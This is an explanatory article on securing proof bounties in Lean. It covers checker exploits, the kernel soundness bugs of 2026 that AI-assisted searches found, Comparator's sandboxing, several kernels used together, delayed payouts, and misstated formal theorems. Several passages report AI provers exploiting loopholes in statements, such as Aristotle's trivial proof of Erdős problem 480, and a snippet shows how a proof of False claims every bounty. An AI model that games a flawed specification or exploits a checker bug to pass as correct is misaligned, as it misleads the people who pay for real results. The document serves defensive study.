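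SafeVerify did not separate the two parts well enough. In January 2026 James Hanson published a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), and both SafeVerify and lean4checker accepted it. Both tools load Lean's compiled files straight into memory and assume that the contents are well formed. Hanson's file contained a malformed number, which led the kernel's built-in arithmetic to accept two contradictory comparisons. As far as he could tell, someone could have used the proof to claim the bounties on Fomin's marketplace.

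GasStationManager released a fix within six hours. SafeVerify was supposed to reject definitions marked as unsafe, but it looked for them only after a step that had silently removed them. Henrik Böving, who develops a rival checker at the Lean FRO, replied that the number was a distraction from the real problem. Compiled files contain memory pointers, and a program that loads such a file follows them without checking them, so an attacker could probably find other ways to attack it. He argued that the only consistent defence is not to load compiled files at all.

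Böving suspected that Rocq had similar weaknesses. Coq's list supports his suspicion. It includes a bug Carneiro found in coqchk, the separate program for rechecking compiled Coq files. Until version 8.19, coqchk did not properly validate those files, so a specially crafted one could make it crash or run an attacker's code.

### Comparator

Böving's checker, Comparator, rejected Hanson's proof. Böving had explained its design in October 2025 in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025). The poster writes a challenge file, which Comparator trusts completely, and the prover writes a solution file, which may be "arbitrarily evil". Carneiro's Metamath Zero separates the two in the same way, so Lean users have adopted part of what Carneiro recommended.

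For the theorem about reversing lists, the challenge would contain the statement with `sorry` as its proof, and the poster would add this configuration:

```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["reverse_twice"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The last line turns on nanoda as a second kernel. According to Reservoir's *Comparator* page, the check then runs as follows:

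1. Comparator compiles the challenge and exports it to a text format that spells out its definitions, statements and proof terms.
2. It compiles the solution in a sandbox. Code in the solution can read the computer's files, but it can write only to the project's build folder and the system's device files, and it has no network access.
3. A separate program, also in a sandbox, exports the compiled solution to the same text format.
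4. Comparator compares the statement of each named theorem in the two exports, along with every definition beneath it. It always includes the basic definitions that the kernel treats specially.
5. It rejects the solution if the proofs use any axiom that is not on the poster's list.
6. It sends the solution through Lean's kernel and, if the poster has asked for it, through nanoda.

If every check passes, the solution proves the posted statement and uses only permitted axioms, and the kernel accepts the proof. The 2014 submission would fail at step 4, because its `False` has a constructor, `I`, and the posted `False` has none.

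Hanson's proof failed because the text format turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, and the proof then no longer passed the kernel. The format also means that nobody has to trust the program that exports the solution. A hostile file might take over that program and make it produce any text, but text that passes the last three steps contains a valid proof of the posted theorem.

The challenge goes first because the solution's code could alter it when it runs. For the same reason, the poster must not compile the solution outside Comparator beforehand. A poster can easily do this by mistake, because opening a submission in a Lean editor to read the proof also runs any code it contains.

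The comparison in step 4 is deliberately strict. The kernel treats `double 3 = 6` and `6 = 6` as the same statement because it can calculate `double 3`, but Comparator compares the terms as written and would not accept one for the other. An honest prover could have a submission rejected because different imports made Lean build the statement slightly differently. The prover can correct the file and resubmit it, whereas a poster who pays for the wrong theorem may never recover the money.

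The core of Comparator was only 176 lines in October 2025. The precautions around it take up most of the running time. Böving reported that one proof of an Erdős problem took 20 seconds on a single processor core. He considered this horribly slow for training AI systems, but that delay hardly matters for a bounty that somebody claims once.

### When the poster leaves the answer open

Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. For example, a poster who wants to know whether a conjecture is true might leave a gap called `answer` for the prover to fill with "true" or "false". The prover must also prove that the conjecture is equivalent to `answer`. But the prover could fill the gap with the conjecture itself. Comparator would accept the resulting proof, which is trivial because every statement is equivalent to itself.

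Comparator can check that the prover's definition has the right type and uses no forbidden axioms, but not whether it is a useful answer. Reservoir therefore advises users to have every such solution checked again, possibly by a person. For a yes-or-no question, the poster can avoid this by posting the conjecture and its negation as separate theorems and paying for a proof of either one.

Checking a proof is harder still when nobody wrote down a trusted statement beforehand. LeanParanoia, a checker for this situation, looks for known tricks, but Reservoir's *LeanParanoia* page warns that it cannot guarantee soundness and recommends comparing critical proofs with a trusted file. Böving called generating that challenge file from the submission an easy trap, because Comparator would then treat the prover's own statement as the trusted one. Bounties avoid this problem because the poster has to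 write the statement before anyone can claim the money.

### What Lean's developers recommend now

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, calls a proof honest if its author is trying to create a valid proof, even if the code has bugs, and malicious if it is written to trick the user. The chapter also counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It recommends using Comparator whenever there is any chance that a proof is malicious.

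For everyday work, Lean's editor shows blue check marks next to a theorem that has passed. They mean little when the author is a stranger. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits got them to appear beside a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as it showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The stronger checks differ in what they cover:

| Check | Finds added axioms and placeholders | Sends proofs through the kernel again | Compares with the posted statement | Isolates the submission |
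|---|---|---|---|---|
| `#print axioms` | Yes, if the file is honest | No | No | No |
| lean4checker | No | Yes | No | No |
| SafeVerify | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comparator | Yes | Yes, with a second kernel if wanted | Yes | Yes |

The Lean Language Reference calls Comparator with an external checker the "gold standard" and lists proof marketplaces, high-reward competitions and unaligned AI as the cases that need it. An earlier version of the chapter, from when Comparator could use only Lean's official kernel, did not list unaligned AI.

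Lean's developers use Comparator on their public AI formalization leaderboard, which accepts any solution that passes, even if people can't read it. For each submission, the leaderboard's software puts only the solver's proof files into a clean copy of the problem and ignores everything else, including any altered version of the challenge. Someone running a bounty could do the same. At least one autograder for university courses also uses Comparator.

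Carneiro's warning still applies to what remains in the trusted base. The sandbox depends on the operating system, and Reservoir gives a special command for running Comparator that works around a known weakness in the sandbox. Comparator also depends on the kernels. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2, attackers could exploit the kernel bug of July 2026 even through Comparator. The poster can still write the wrong theorem, and Comparator cannot prevent front-running because it does not establish who found the proof.

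## Bugs in the checker and how to limit what they cost

A mistake in one formal statement puts one bounty at risk. A soundness bug in the kernel puts every bounty at risk, because it lets someone prove `False`, and any other theorem then follows in one line. If `oops` is a proof of `False`, a thief can submit this:

```
theorem reverse_twice {α : Type} (l : List α) :
    l.reverse.reverse = l := oops.elim
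theorem next_bounty : NextStatement := oops.elim
```

Someone who gets a checker to accept a proof of `False` does not need to understand the theorems or know whether they are true to collect the bounties, and could even collect those on both a conjecture and its negation. Proofgold still had more than 10,000 unresolved bounties in April 2025, and anyone who got its checker to accept such a proof could in principle have claimed them all.

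Switching to another proof assistant does not remove the risk. Paulson, who criticized Lean's design after its failure in July 2026, acknowledged that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. He added that, for all he knew, someone would find "a new and monstrous bug" the next day.

### What people and AI systems found in 2026

Soundness bugs in Rocq used to appear about once a year. In March 2026 Tristan Stérin searched for them with Claude Opus 4.6 and some tips from experts. In about 72 hours of computing, the search found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq. It also found three in independent kernels for Lean, but none in Lean's official kernel.

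The official kernel's clean record lasted four months. On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). While the kernel works inside a function, it gives the function's argument a temporary name. A finished definition must not contain such names, because they mean nothing outside the function. The kernel checked this for theorems and ordinary definitions but not for opaque definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later calculations. To exploit the bug, an attacker had to run a program in the same process as the kernel, so people who used Comparator were safe.

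Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry` and no extra axioms. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix one hour later, according to de Moura's postmortem.

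The bug Kumar found was in the kernel step that replaces a nested type with simpler declarations. A type can have phantom parameters, which none of its constructors' fields mention. The translation dropped these parameters, so the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that this bug worked even against Comparator. That fits Henrik Böving's description of Comparator in January as a judge that nobody could trick without finding a bug in the kernel itself.

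Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, scored the bug 7.1 out of 10, and the security firm VulnCheck scored it 6.8 in *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, so neither treated it as an emergency. Both scores reflect that victims must build or check the attacker's project themselves, but a bounty's server does this automatically for any stranger who submits a proof. Brossard also advised organizations that use Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs with the repaired kernel. A library can recover this way, but a bounty may never get back money it has already paid out.

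The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could get past Comparator if the poster relied on the official kernel alone. One was Kumar's bug. In the other, the kernel failed to recognize that some complicated universe-level expressions could simplify to the level of `Prop`, the type of all statements.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), from 21 August, describes three more ways to reach `False`.

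Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must forbid extracting data from a proof. Otherwise one proof that an even number exists might yield 2 and another might yield 4, which would make 2 equal to 4. The kernel must therefore determine which types are statements. Because of a bug, when it could not reduce a type far enough to determine this, it treated the type as data instead of rejecting the term. The first fix missed a second copy of the faulty code, in the file for inductive types.

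Another bug came from how Lean's kernel stored the results of its equality test. Even if a equals b and b equals c, the test may not find that a equals c, but the kernel stored results as though it always would. The result for a and c could then depend on which comparisons the kernel had already made. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the problem using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent used it to build two different proofs of `False`.

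The remaining bug was in how Lean manages memory, not in its logic. Lean counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free the space when none remain. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, the counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. The same release required a newer version of GMP, the library the kernel uses for arithmetic on large numbers, because older versions give wrong results in rare cases.

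| Fixed in | What the official kernel got wrong | What would have stopped a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | Did not look for temporary names in opaque definitions | Comparator |
| 4.32.2 | Did not check arguments for phantom parameters | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 4.33.0 | Did not recognize some levels that can simplify to that of `Prop` | nanoda |
| 4.33.1 | Treated types it could not classify as data | Probably lean4lean |
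| 4.33.1 | Stored equality results as though they always chained | nanoda |
| 4.33.1 | Let a memory counter overflow | nanoda |

With two further bugs in 4.33.0 that did not affect Comparator, this makes eight soundness fixes in a month.

In September, Trail of Bits found another way to prove `False` while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The logical definition and compiled version of a Lean string-slicing function gave different answers for an enormous position. The bug was outside the kernel, and the proof needed `native_decide`, which added an extra axiom to the proof's axiom list. A bounty that allowed only the three standard axioms would have rejected it. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report, and the mismatch was gone within five days.

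In the January discussion of Hanson's exploit, Böving suspected that nobody had yet attacked Lean through corrupted memory because too few people in the community had the skill and the inclination. AI models now supply much of the skill, and Stérin, Hulin, Kumar, Selsam and Trail of Bits all used them. After the July bug, de Moura commented that "this is going to keep happening".

### How much a second kernel helps

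In March, de Moura had argued that independent kernels make an attack far harder. A false proof has to get past all of them, and people who write kernels separately should rarely make the same mistake. If an attacker had an independent one in ten chance of fooling each of two kernels, the chance of fooling both would be one in a hundred.

The Collatz case revealed a weakness in this reasoning. nanoda checked the arguments that Lean's kernel ignored, but the version that accepted Kumar's proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a structure, nanoda did not confirm that the expression named the right structure. Kumar's proof exploited both this bug and the one in Lean's kernel. An attack can therefore get past two kernels that share no bug if one proof exploits a different bug in each.

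Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report. According to de Moura's postmortem, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner suggested that both bugs came to light at that time because models strong enough to find them had just become available. If the model had read the report, attackers can learn from every public fix what to try on people who have not yet updated. If Breitner is right, attackers can also use these models to find such bugs without seeing a fix.

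De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still worked, since the attack had required two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. The bug in which Lean's kernel treated unclassifiable types as data came three weeks later. nanoda had the same bug and accepted the same false proof. This second case is a more serious problem for de Moura's argument, because updating would not have helped. Kernels that implement the same complicated rules are likely to get the same difficult parts wrong.

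A weaker version of the argument still holds. An up-to-date nanoda would have stopped four of the six bugs in the table, and Comparator would have stopped a fifth. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, Mario Carneiro's kernel written in Lean, does not have the sixth. lean4lean did have the July bug, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. A bounty that required Comparator and current versions of all three kernels to accept a proof would probably have rejected every false proof found that summer. That is a good reason to use several kernels, but it does not justify multiplying the probabilities, because the same AI model can search all the kernels at once for a false proof that they all accept.

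### The Lean Kernel Arena

Someone who wants to use several kernels can compare them on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that runs checkers on a shared set of tests. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, including ones in COBOL, TeX and assembly language. The tests included 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Checkers can also decline a test, for example because they lack a feature. The site ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, then by speed. This order suits a bounty, because accepting an invalid proof loses money, while rejecting a valid one usually just causes a delay.

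The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean each rejected all 97 invalid proofs, although lean4lean also rejected seven valid ones. Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof. An earlier version of the suite had only 49 invalid proofs, so the tests are getting harder. But a perfect score only means that a kernel rejects the kinds of invalid proof people have thought to test so far. Lean's official kernel could have passed any test suite written before July and still had the phantom-parameter bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 before the fix.

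Some checkers also share code, so fewer are independent than the total suggests. For instance, nanobruijn and sonanoda are modified copies of nanoda and may inherit its mistakes, while kiota was written from scratch. A poster who adds a third kernel should choose one with its own code, even if a fork is faster.

Checking a proof with several kernels takes little computing time. By the Arena's measurements, the official kernel takes 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Nanoda takes 16 minutes and lean4lean takes 40. All three together take an hour and a half, and most submissions are far smaller than Mathlib.

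evmlean, one of the entries, is a Lean kernel that runs on the Ethereum blockchain's virtual machine, so the smart contract for an automatic bounty could check a proof itself instead of trusting a server to report the result. It is not ready for this yet, because the program exceeds Ethereum's current size limit and declined 44 of the 150 valid proofs, including the one that contains only the opening part of Lean's core library. A contract that relied on evmlean alone would also lose the protection of a second kernel.

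### Kernels with proofs of their own

Tests and extra kernels can only catch the mistakes they happen to cover, while a proof about the kernel can rule out whole classes of mistakes. Carneiro (2025) argues in *Lean4Lean* that careful programming is not enough. Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel, but Lean 4's kernel added built-in arithmetic, nested types and direct access to structure fields to make it faster, and these additions brought soundness bugs.

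Carneiro has proved the correctness of lean4lean's main functions, which compute the type of a term, evaluate expressions and test whether two expressions are equal. The proofs assume that the library of earlier definitions stays fixed. He has not finished the proofs for inductive types, for access to the fields of structures, or for adding new definitions to the library, without which a kernel is not much use. The bugs of 2026 mostly involved these features. The phantom-parameter bug was in the code for inductive types, and both of nanoda's bugs involved access to fields.

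The finished proofs also depend on an unproved conjecture that each term has only one type, apart from different ways of writing that type. Carneiro thought he had proved this in his 2019 master's thesis but later found an error in the argument. The error does not cast doubt on Lean's consistency, because other arguments for consistency don't use the conjecture, but the proof that the checker works needs it or something similar.

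Carneiro's work has already uncovered a soundness bug in the kernel. He found it while investigating why he could not prove a theorem about how the kernel counts variables. The kernel stored the count in a fixed number of bits. If the count did not fit, the program printed an error and continued with a count of zero, which Carneiro calls "the worst possible answer". Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

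MetaRocq is a similar project for Rocq and has proved more about a smaller part of its system. Its type checker accepts exactly the terms that the rules of Rocq's core language allow. It also always finishes, assuming that every calculation with a well-typed term ends, as *A Lazy, Concurrent Convertibility Checker* (2025) notes. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent system like Rocq cannot prove its own consistency. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) describes the result as replacing a trusted code base with a "Trusted Theory Base", meaning that users trust the rules of the logic instead of the program that applies them.

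MetaRocq does not check that recursive functions terminate. It assumes that Rocq's own termination check is correct, but that check has caused soundness bugs. According to Carneiro, MetaRocq also lacks features needed to check Rocq's standard library, so it cannot yet be used to check proofs submitted for a typical Rocq bounty.

The correctness proof for HOL Light covers the most. John Harrison began this work in 2006 by proving HOL Light's rules sound within HOL Light itself. *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out that his proof did not cover OCaml, the language HOL Light is written in. At the time, OCaml programs could change strings in place, so someone could prove one theorem and then edit it to state another, as Hales's *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) explains. The CakeML version of the kernel closed this gap, and CakeML also has a verified compiler. In 2022 Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus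 Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell published Candle, a version of HOL Light with a correctness proof that extends down to the machine code. Kumar also published the Collatz "disproof".

For Lean, the nearest equivalent is con-leche, the kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent in 2026. In the Arena it accepted none of the invalid proofs, though it declined three of them and six of the valid ones. It checked Mathlib in 17 minutes, half the official kernel's time. But con-leche runs on the same Lean runtime that let the memory counter overflow in August, and a proof about the kernel's code does not rule out such a failure. For a Lean bounty, con-leche and nanoda therefore make a better pair than either would with the official kernel. Con-leche's proof guards against mistakes in the logic, and nanoda guards against many faults in the runtime because it does not use it.

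### Limiting the loss

Even with good kernels, a poster should plan for someone proving `False`. The simplest precaution is to delay payment. The poster accepts a claim, waits perhaps 30 days, and then checks the proof again with the latest version of every kernel. This works even if nobody suspects the claim, as long as somebody finds the bug and the developers fix it in time. Someone who had used Kumar's proof to claim a bounty on 25 July would have failed the second check on 24 August, because the repaired kernel came out on 28 July. With a delay of only a day or two, the poster would have paid them.

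The second check can also reject a valid proof, for example because the proof exceeds a resource limit. Lean 4.33.0 changed how the kernel limits deep recursion, and 4.33.1 introduced a default limit of 128 MB on the size of numbers. The poster can let the prover raise such limits, or repair the proof and keep their place in the queue.

A standing bounty on `False`, run through the same checker as every other bounty, can work as an alarm. If the checker accepts a proof of `False`, it is broken, so the system pays the finder and freezes all other payouts without anyone having to judge whether the alarm is genuine. Once the developers have fixed the bug, the poster rechecks all pending claims and pays for the valid ones. The July fix took an hour, so honest provers might wait only a few extra days. The rules should still limit how long a freeze can last, or a poster could use one to avoid paying.

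Freezing payouts quickly is more important when people report bugs in public, because thieves can read the reports as easily as bounty posters can. According to Brossard, Lean had no security policy and no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities in early August 2026.

How large should the reward for `False` be? Let S be the total value of the open bounties and q the chance that a false proof goes unnoticed until the delay ends. Someone who has found a soundness bug can claim the bounties and expect to gain qS, or can disclose the bug and collect a reward R. Disclosure pays at least as well if

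R ≥ qS.

With $200,000 in open bounties and a one in ten chance of going unnoticed, the reward should be at least $20,000. Without a delay, that chance would be close to 1 and the reward would have to match the full $200,000. If, for illustration, each week of delay halves the chance, the reward falls to $100,000 after one week and $12,500 after four. A longer delay saves the poster money but makes honest provers wait longer to be paid.

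The first problem with this calculation is that nobody knows q, and a thief can influence it. Claiming every bounty at once would attract attention, as would a sudden proof of a famous conjecture. A thief might instead claim a single obscure bounty of $50,000 with an even chance of going unnoticed. The expected gain is $25,000, more than the $20,000 reward. The poster should therefore calculate qS for whichever selection of bounties makes it largest, not just for all of them together.

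The same bug may also work on other marketplaces that use the same kernel. If five of them each have $200,000 in open bounties, the bug could be worth $1 million to a thief. Each marketplace would prefer that the others pay for finding it, so a shared reward fund would make more sense than separate ones.

The condition R ≥ qS omits other factors that might make a smaller reward sufficient. Many people would never steal, and a thief whose identity is known risks prosecution. A thief who waits also risks getting neither the bounties nor the reward, because someone else may report the bug first. But the condition only covers people who already have a bug. To persuade honest people to search for one, the reward also has to cover the cost of searches that find nothing.

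Finally, a poster may have to pay the reward more than once. At $20,000 each, the eight soundness fixes of July and August would have cost $160,000, almost as much as the bounties they protected. Paying only for a proof of `False` that passes the current version of the bounty's complete checker is much cheaper. Of those eight bugs, only the one that nanoda shared is known to have worked against current versions of both the official kernel and nanoda, so a bounty that used both might have paid $20,000.

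A cap reduces S directly, but it has to apply to the total. Limiting each bounty to $10,000 achieves little if there are twenty of them, because a proof of `False` wins all twenty. A marketplace can instead limit its total weekly payouts. If the limit is $50,000, someone who goes unnoticed for one week of payouts gets at most that much, and with q at 0.1 a reward of $5,000 would be enough to match qS. Honest provers who finish in the same week may then have to wait to be paid.

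Hirai, whose Proof Market had to pay out for a proof of `False`, later said that he trusts bounties more than proof checkers. This is reasonable, because anyone can see that a large reward for `False` has gone unclaimed for years, while few people can judge a kernel's code. However, an unclaimed reward is good evidence that a checker is sound only while claiming it is more attractive than using a bug to steal the other bounties. If the reward stays at $20,000 while the open bounties grow to $2 million, a thief with a one in ten chance of going unnoticed can expect $200,000, ten times the reward.

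## Theorems whose formal statement says the wrong thing

Even if the checker has no bugs, a prover can collect a bounty unfairly when the formal statement is easier to prove than the theorem the poster had in mind. The prover submits a valid proof of the statement as written, the kernel accepts it, Comparator confirms that the statements match, and the poster pays for something useless. Adding more kernels doesn't help, because they all check the proof against the same faulty statement.

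### How a valid proof can be worthless

The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Someone might post it like this:

```
theorem twin_primes (N : ℕ) : ∃ p q : ℕ,
    N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p ≠ q ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (q - p)^2 ≤ 4 := sorry
```

In words, for every N there are two different primes above N whose difference, squared, is at most 4. The poster squares the difference so that the order of p and q doesn't matter. In ordinary arithmetic this is the twin prime conjecture, but in Lean it is easy to prove, because subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. Lean evaluates 11 − 13 as 0, not −2. A prover can take any two different primes above N, call the larger one p, and get (q − p)² = 0. The proof needs only Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes.

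Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so the library assigns one where mathematicians would call an expression undefined. Dividing by zero gives zero, and so does taking the square root of a negative real number. These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, and they spare users from proving that a divisor is nonzero every time they write a fraction. But a formal statement can differ from the intended theorem if its author assumes that these operations have their usual meaning.

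They can also make the formal statement of a true theorem false. One problem in FormalMATH, a large collection of formal statements, concerns numbers of the form a² + 1 and b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Every number of the first form also has the second form. For instance, 2 is 1² + 1, and b = 3 gives 9 − 12 + 5 = 2. But Lean evaluates 9 − 12 as 0 and gets 5. No other b gives 2 either, so the formal statement is false and nobody could collect a bounty on it.

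Contradictory hypotheses make a theorem worthless too, since they lead to a proof of `False`. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give an example from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite word that repeats every N letters, where N is the smallest such number. The formal version expressed this by saying that no number below N is a period of the word:

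```
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The formal hypothesis covers every shift of fewer than N places, including a shift of zero, which leaves any word unchanged. No word satisfies this hypothesis, so an AI model could derive a contradiction and prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics. The correct hypothesis covers only shifts greater than zero and less than N, and CombiBench has since fixed the problem.

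A wrong definition can have the same effect. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's open collection of formal problem statements, gives the example of a polynomial with odd coefficients. The original definition required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. But in 1 + x + x², the coefficient of x³ and every higher power is 0, which is even. Every polynomial has this problem above its degree, so none meets the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials is true simply because there are none. The corrected definition covers only coefficients up to the polynomial's degree. Comparator detects when a prover changes a definition, but it doesn't check whether the poster's original definition is correct. A faulty definition of sine and cosine also turned up in Agent Hunt, an experiment with bounties for AI agents.

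### How common the mistakes are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections that researchers use to test AI provers: miniF2F (488 olympiad-level problems), ProofNet (371 undergraduate exercises), FormalMATH (5,560 problems from olympiad to undergraduate level), CombiBench (100 problems) and ProverBench (325 problems, mostly from textbooks and tutorials). They checked 13 releases, including later versions and subsets, with 10,318 statements in total.

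They wrote programs in Lean that look for risky expressions. When a program finds a fraction a/b, for example, it tries to prove from the theorem's hypotheses that b is not zero, and issues a warning if it fails. Other programs try small values in search of a counterexample, or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. The audit produced 4,833 findings, and 398 of them came with mechanical proof of a defect. These were the main types:

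| Possible or proven defect | Findings |
|---|---|
| Division by something that may be zero | 1,518 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers that may stop at zero | 796 |
| Square root, logarithm or similar function outside its usual domain | 540 |
| Division of whole numbers that drops the remainder | 538 |
| An axiom in the problem file | 199 |
| A counterexample to the theorem | 79 |

The table leaves out some smaller categories, and the same mistake can appear in several releases. The team labelled 55 of the ProverBench warnings by hand and found that 42 were real problems.

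Of the 398 proven defects, 208 are in ProverBench. Nearly all of those 208 are axioms, and a bounty's checker would reject any proof that used them. The other four collections have 190 proven defects in 9,993 statements, or about one for every fifty. The true rate must be higher, because the programs can't check whether a statement matches the problem it came from.

Misstated theorems can hurt either side of a bounty. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two AI provers on 20 statements with proven defects. Neither solved any, because the statements were unprovable, but after correction one solved three and the other solved two. Some statements in ProofNet were instead too weak, and the provers' scores fell once they had to prove the corrected versions.

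Human review reduces these mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. People with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*, yet contributors have corrected 291 misstatements. In 140 cases the formal version misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a hypothesis, and in 103 the contributor overlooked how Lean treats a type or an operation. Nine were slips of syntax, such as misplaced brackets. The other 39 came from sources that relied on an unstated convention or contained an error.

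After one release, the maintainers audited a sample of 100 statements and found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Four were unprovable, so nobody could have claimed a bounty on them. Three were weaker than intended, so a bounty might have paid for less than the poster wanted. The other seven were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals. Only half the sample were research-level results, so the error rate could well be higher for bounties on research problems.

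### When an AI system finds the loophole

Erdős problem 480 concerns infinite sequences of numbers between 0 and 1. It asks whether there are always infinitely many pairs m and n for which

|x₍ₘ₊ₙ₎ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5 · n).

The formal version required m to be nonzero, but it should have required n to be nonzero. If n is zero, the left side is xₘ − xₘ, which is 0. The right side is a division by zero, which Lean also evaluates as 0, so the inequality holds for every m. The mathematician John Baez noted that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had exploited the error to find a trivial proof.

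Problem 728 was faulty before anyone formalized it, so even a faithful translation would have had the same fault. The problem is whether a!·b! can divide n!·(a + b − n)! when a + b is larger than n by more than a given multiple of log n, and a and b are not too small compared with n. Erdős did not limit how much larger a + b could be, so one can take n = 1 and b = a + 1, because a!·(a + 1)! always divides (2a)!. For example, when a = 3, 144 divides 720.

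The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* added an upper limit on a + b, also in terms of log n, which rules out such solutions. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle proved a result with a gap of this logarithmic size. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) calls #728 the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own.

People sometimes disagree about whether a solution exploits a loophole. In November 2025 Aristotle proved a formal version of Erdős problem 124. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, commented in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) that it was a correct proof of a question Erdős had asked in two problem collections in 1997. But Erdős and his co-authors had asked a harder version in an earlier paper, and the proof appeared not to apply to that version. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the question in 1997. Ammanamanchi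 and colleagues call the formal version a misformalization, while *Formal Conjectures* mentions only an unintended extra hypothesis that the proof did not use. If there had been a bounty, a poster who wanted the harder version and a prover who had solved the easier one would both have had a reasonable case.

Problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several meanings for sets of whole numbers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that an AI system disproved part of the problem under one meaning and proved it under another. It remains open under a third. The result that earns a bounty therefore depends on which meaning the poster chooses.

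### Testing a statement before the bounty opens

A poster can start by deriving simple consequences from the statement. If `twin_primes` had its intended meaning, it would quickly follow that some pair of primes above 100 differs by exactly 2. The poster would fail to derive this and notice the problem with subtraction. But this test can't detect a false statement, because a false statement implies everything, including the consequences the poster checks.

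The poster should therefore also try to prove the negation. This would have exposed the missing "nonzero" in Bailey's bounty on π. Google DeepMind's AI prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, and most of its successes reveal misstatements.

A cheap proof of a supposedly hard theorem is a reason to reread the formal statement. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models up to $300 for each of 68 conjectures that Bloom had chosen for their difficulty and interest. GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the others none. However, in one of several further attempts, GPT-6 Astra disproved one of those two for $47, so a low price does not prove that the formal statement differs from the intended conjecture.

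The poster can rule out contradictory hypotheses by proving that some example satisfies them. For the CombiBench problem, the poster could try the word that repeats "aab" forever. Its smallest period is 3, but the proof would fail at the requirement that zero is not a period. This check does not work for every theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that certain equations have no solutions, so a proof that assumes a solution has to end in a contradiction.

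Known cases are a good way to test definitions if they are varied enough. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test statements for this purpose. Its definition of polynomial growth for groups had an error that some tests would miss. A group is an algebraic structure, such as the integers under addition. It has polynomial growth if, for some constants C and d, you can reach at most C·nᵈ elements in n steps for every positive n. The formal definition also required this for n = 0. You can reach one element in zero steps, but C·0ᵈ is zero unless d = 0. This forced d to be 0, which limited the group to C elements, so only finite groups qualified. A test on a finite group would have passed, but a test on the integers, where you can reach 2n + 1 elements in n steps, would have exposed the mistake.

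Two people can also formalize the theorem separately and prove that their versions are equivalent. If one version has a loophole and the other doesn't, the proof of equivalence will be about as hard as the theorem itself, which should make them suspicious. The method takes more work than it seems to, because definitions that mathematicians use interchangeably can be hard to prove equivalent in Lean. It also fails if both people share a misunderstanding or copy the same faulty source, as they would have with problem 728.

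Reviewers can also mistake a true formal statement for a false one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a ProofNet exercise about linear maps whose formal version omits the hypothesis that a vector space has finite dimension. The theorem is true without this hypothesis, although they write that it is needed. The proof requires only a complement to a subspace, and the axiom of choice guarantees one in any dimension. A bounty on the formal version would therefore have been sound, even though it differs from the textbook version.

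AI reviewers catch most errors but raise many false alarms. On 92 labeled problems, GPT-5.2 flagged 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its warnings were right. That would be tiresome for someone checking thousands of statements, but someone with $10,000 at stake on one theorem can easily read about four warnings to find a real error.

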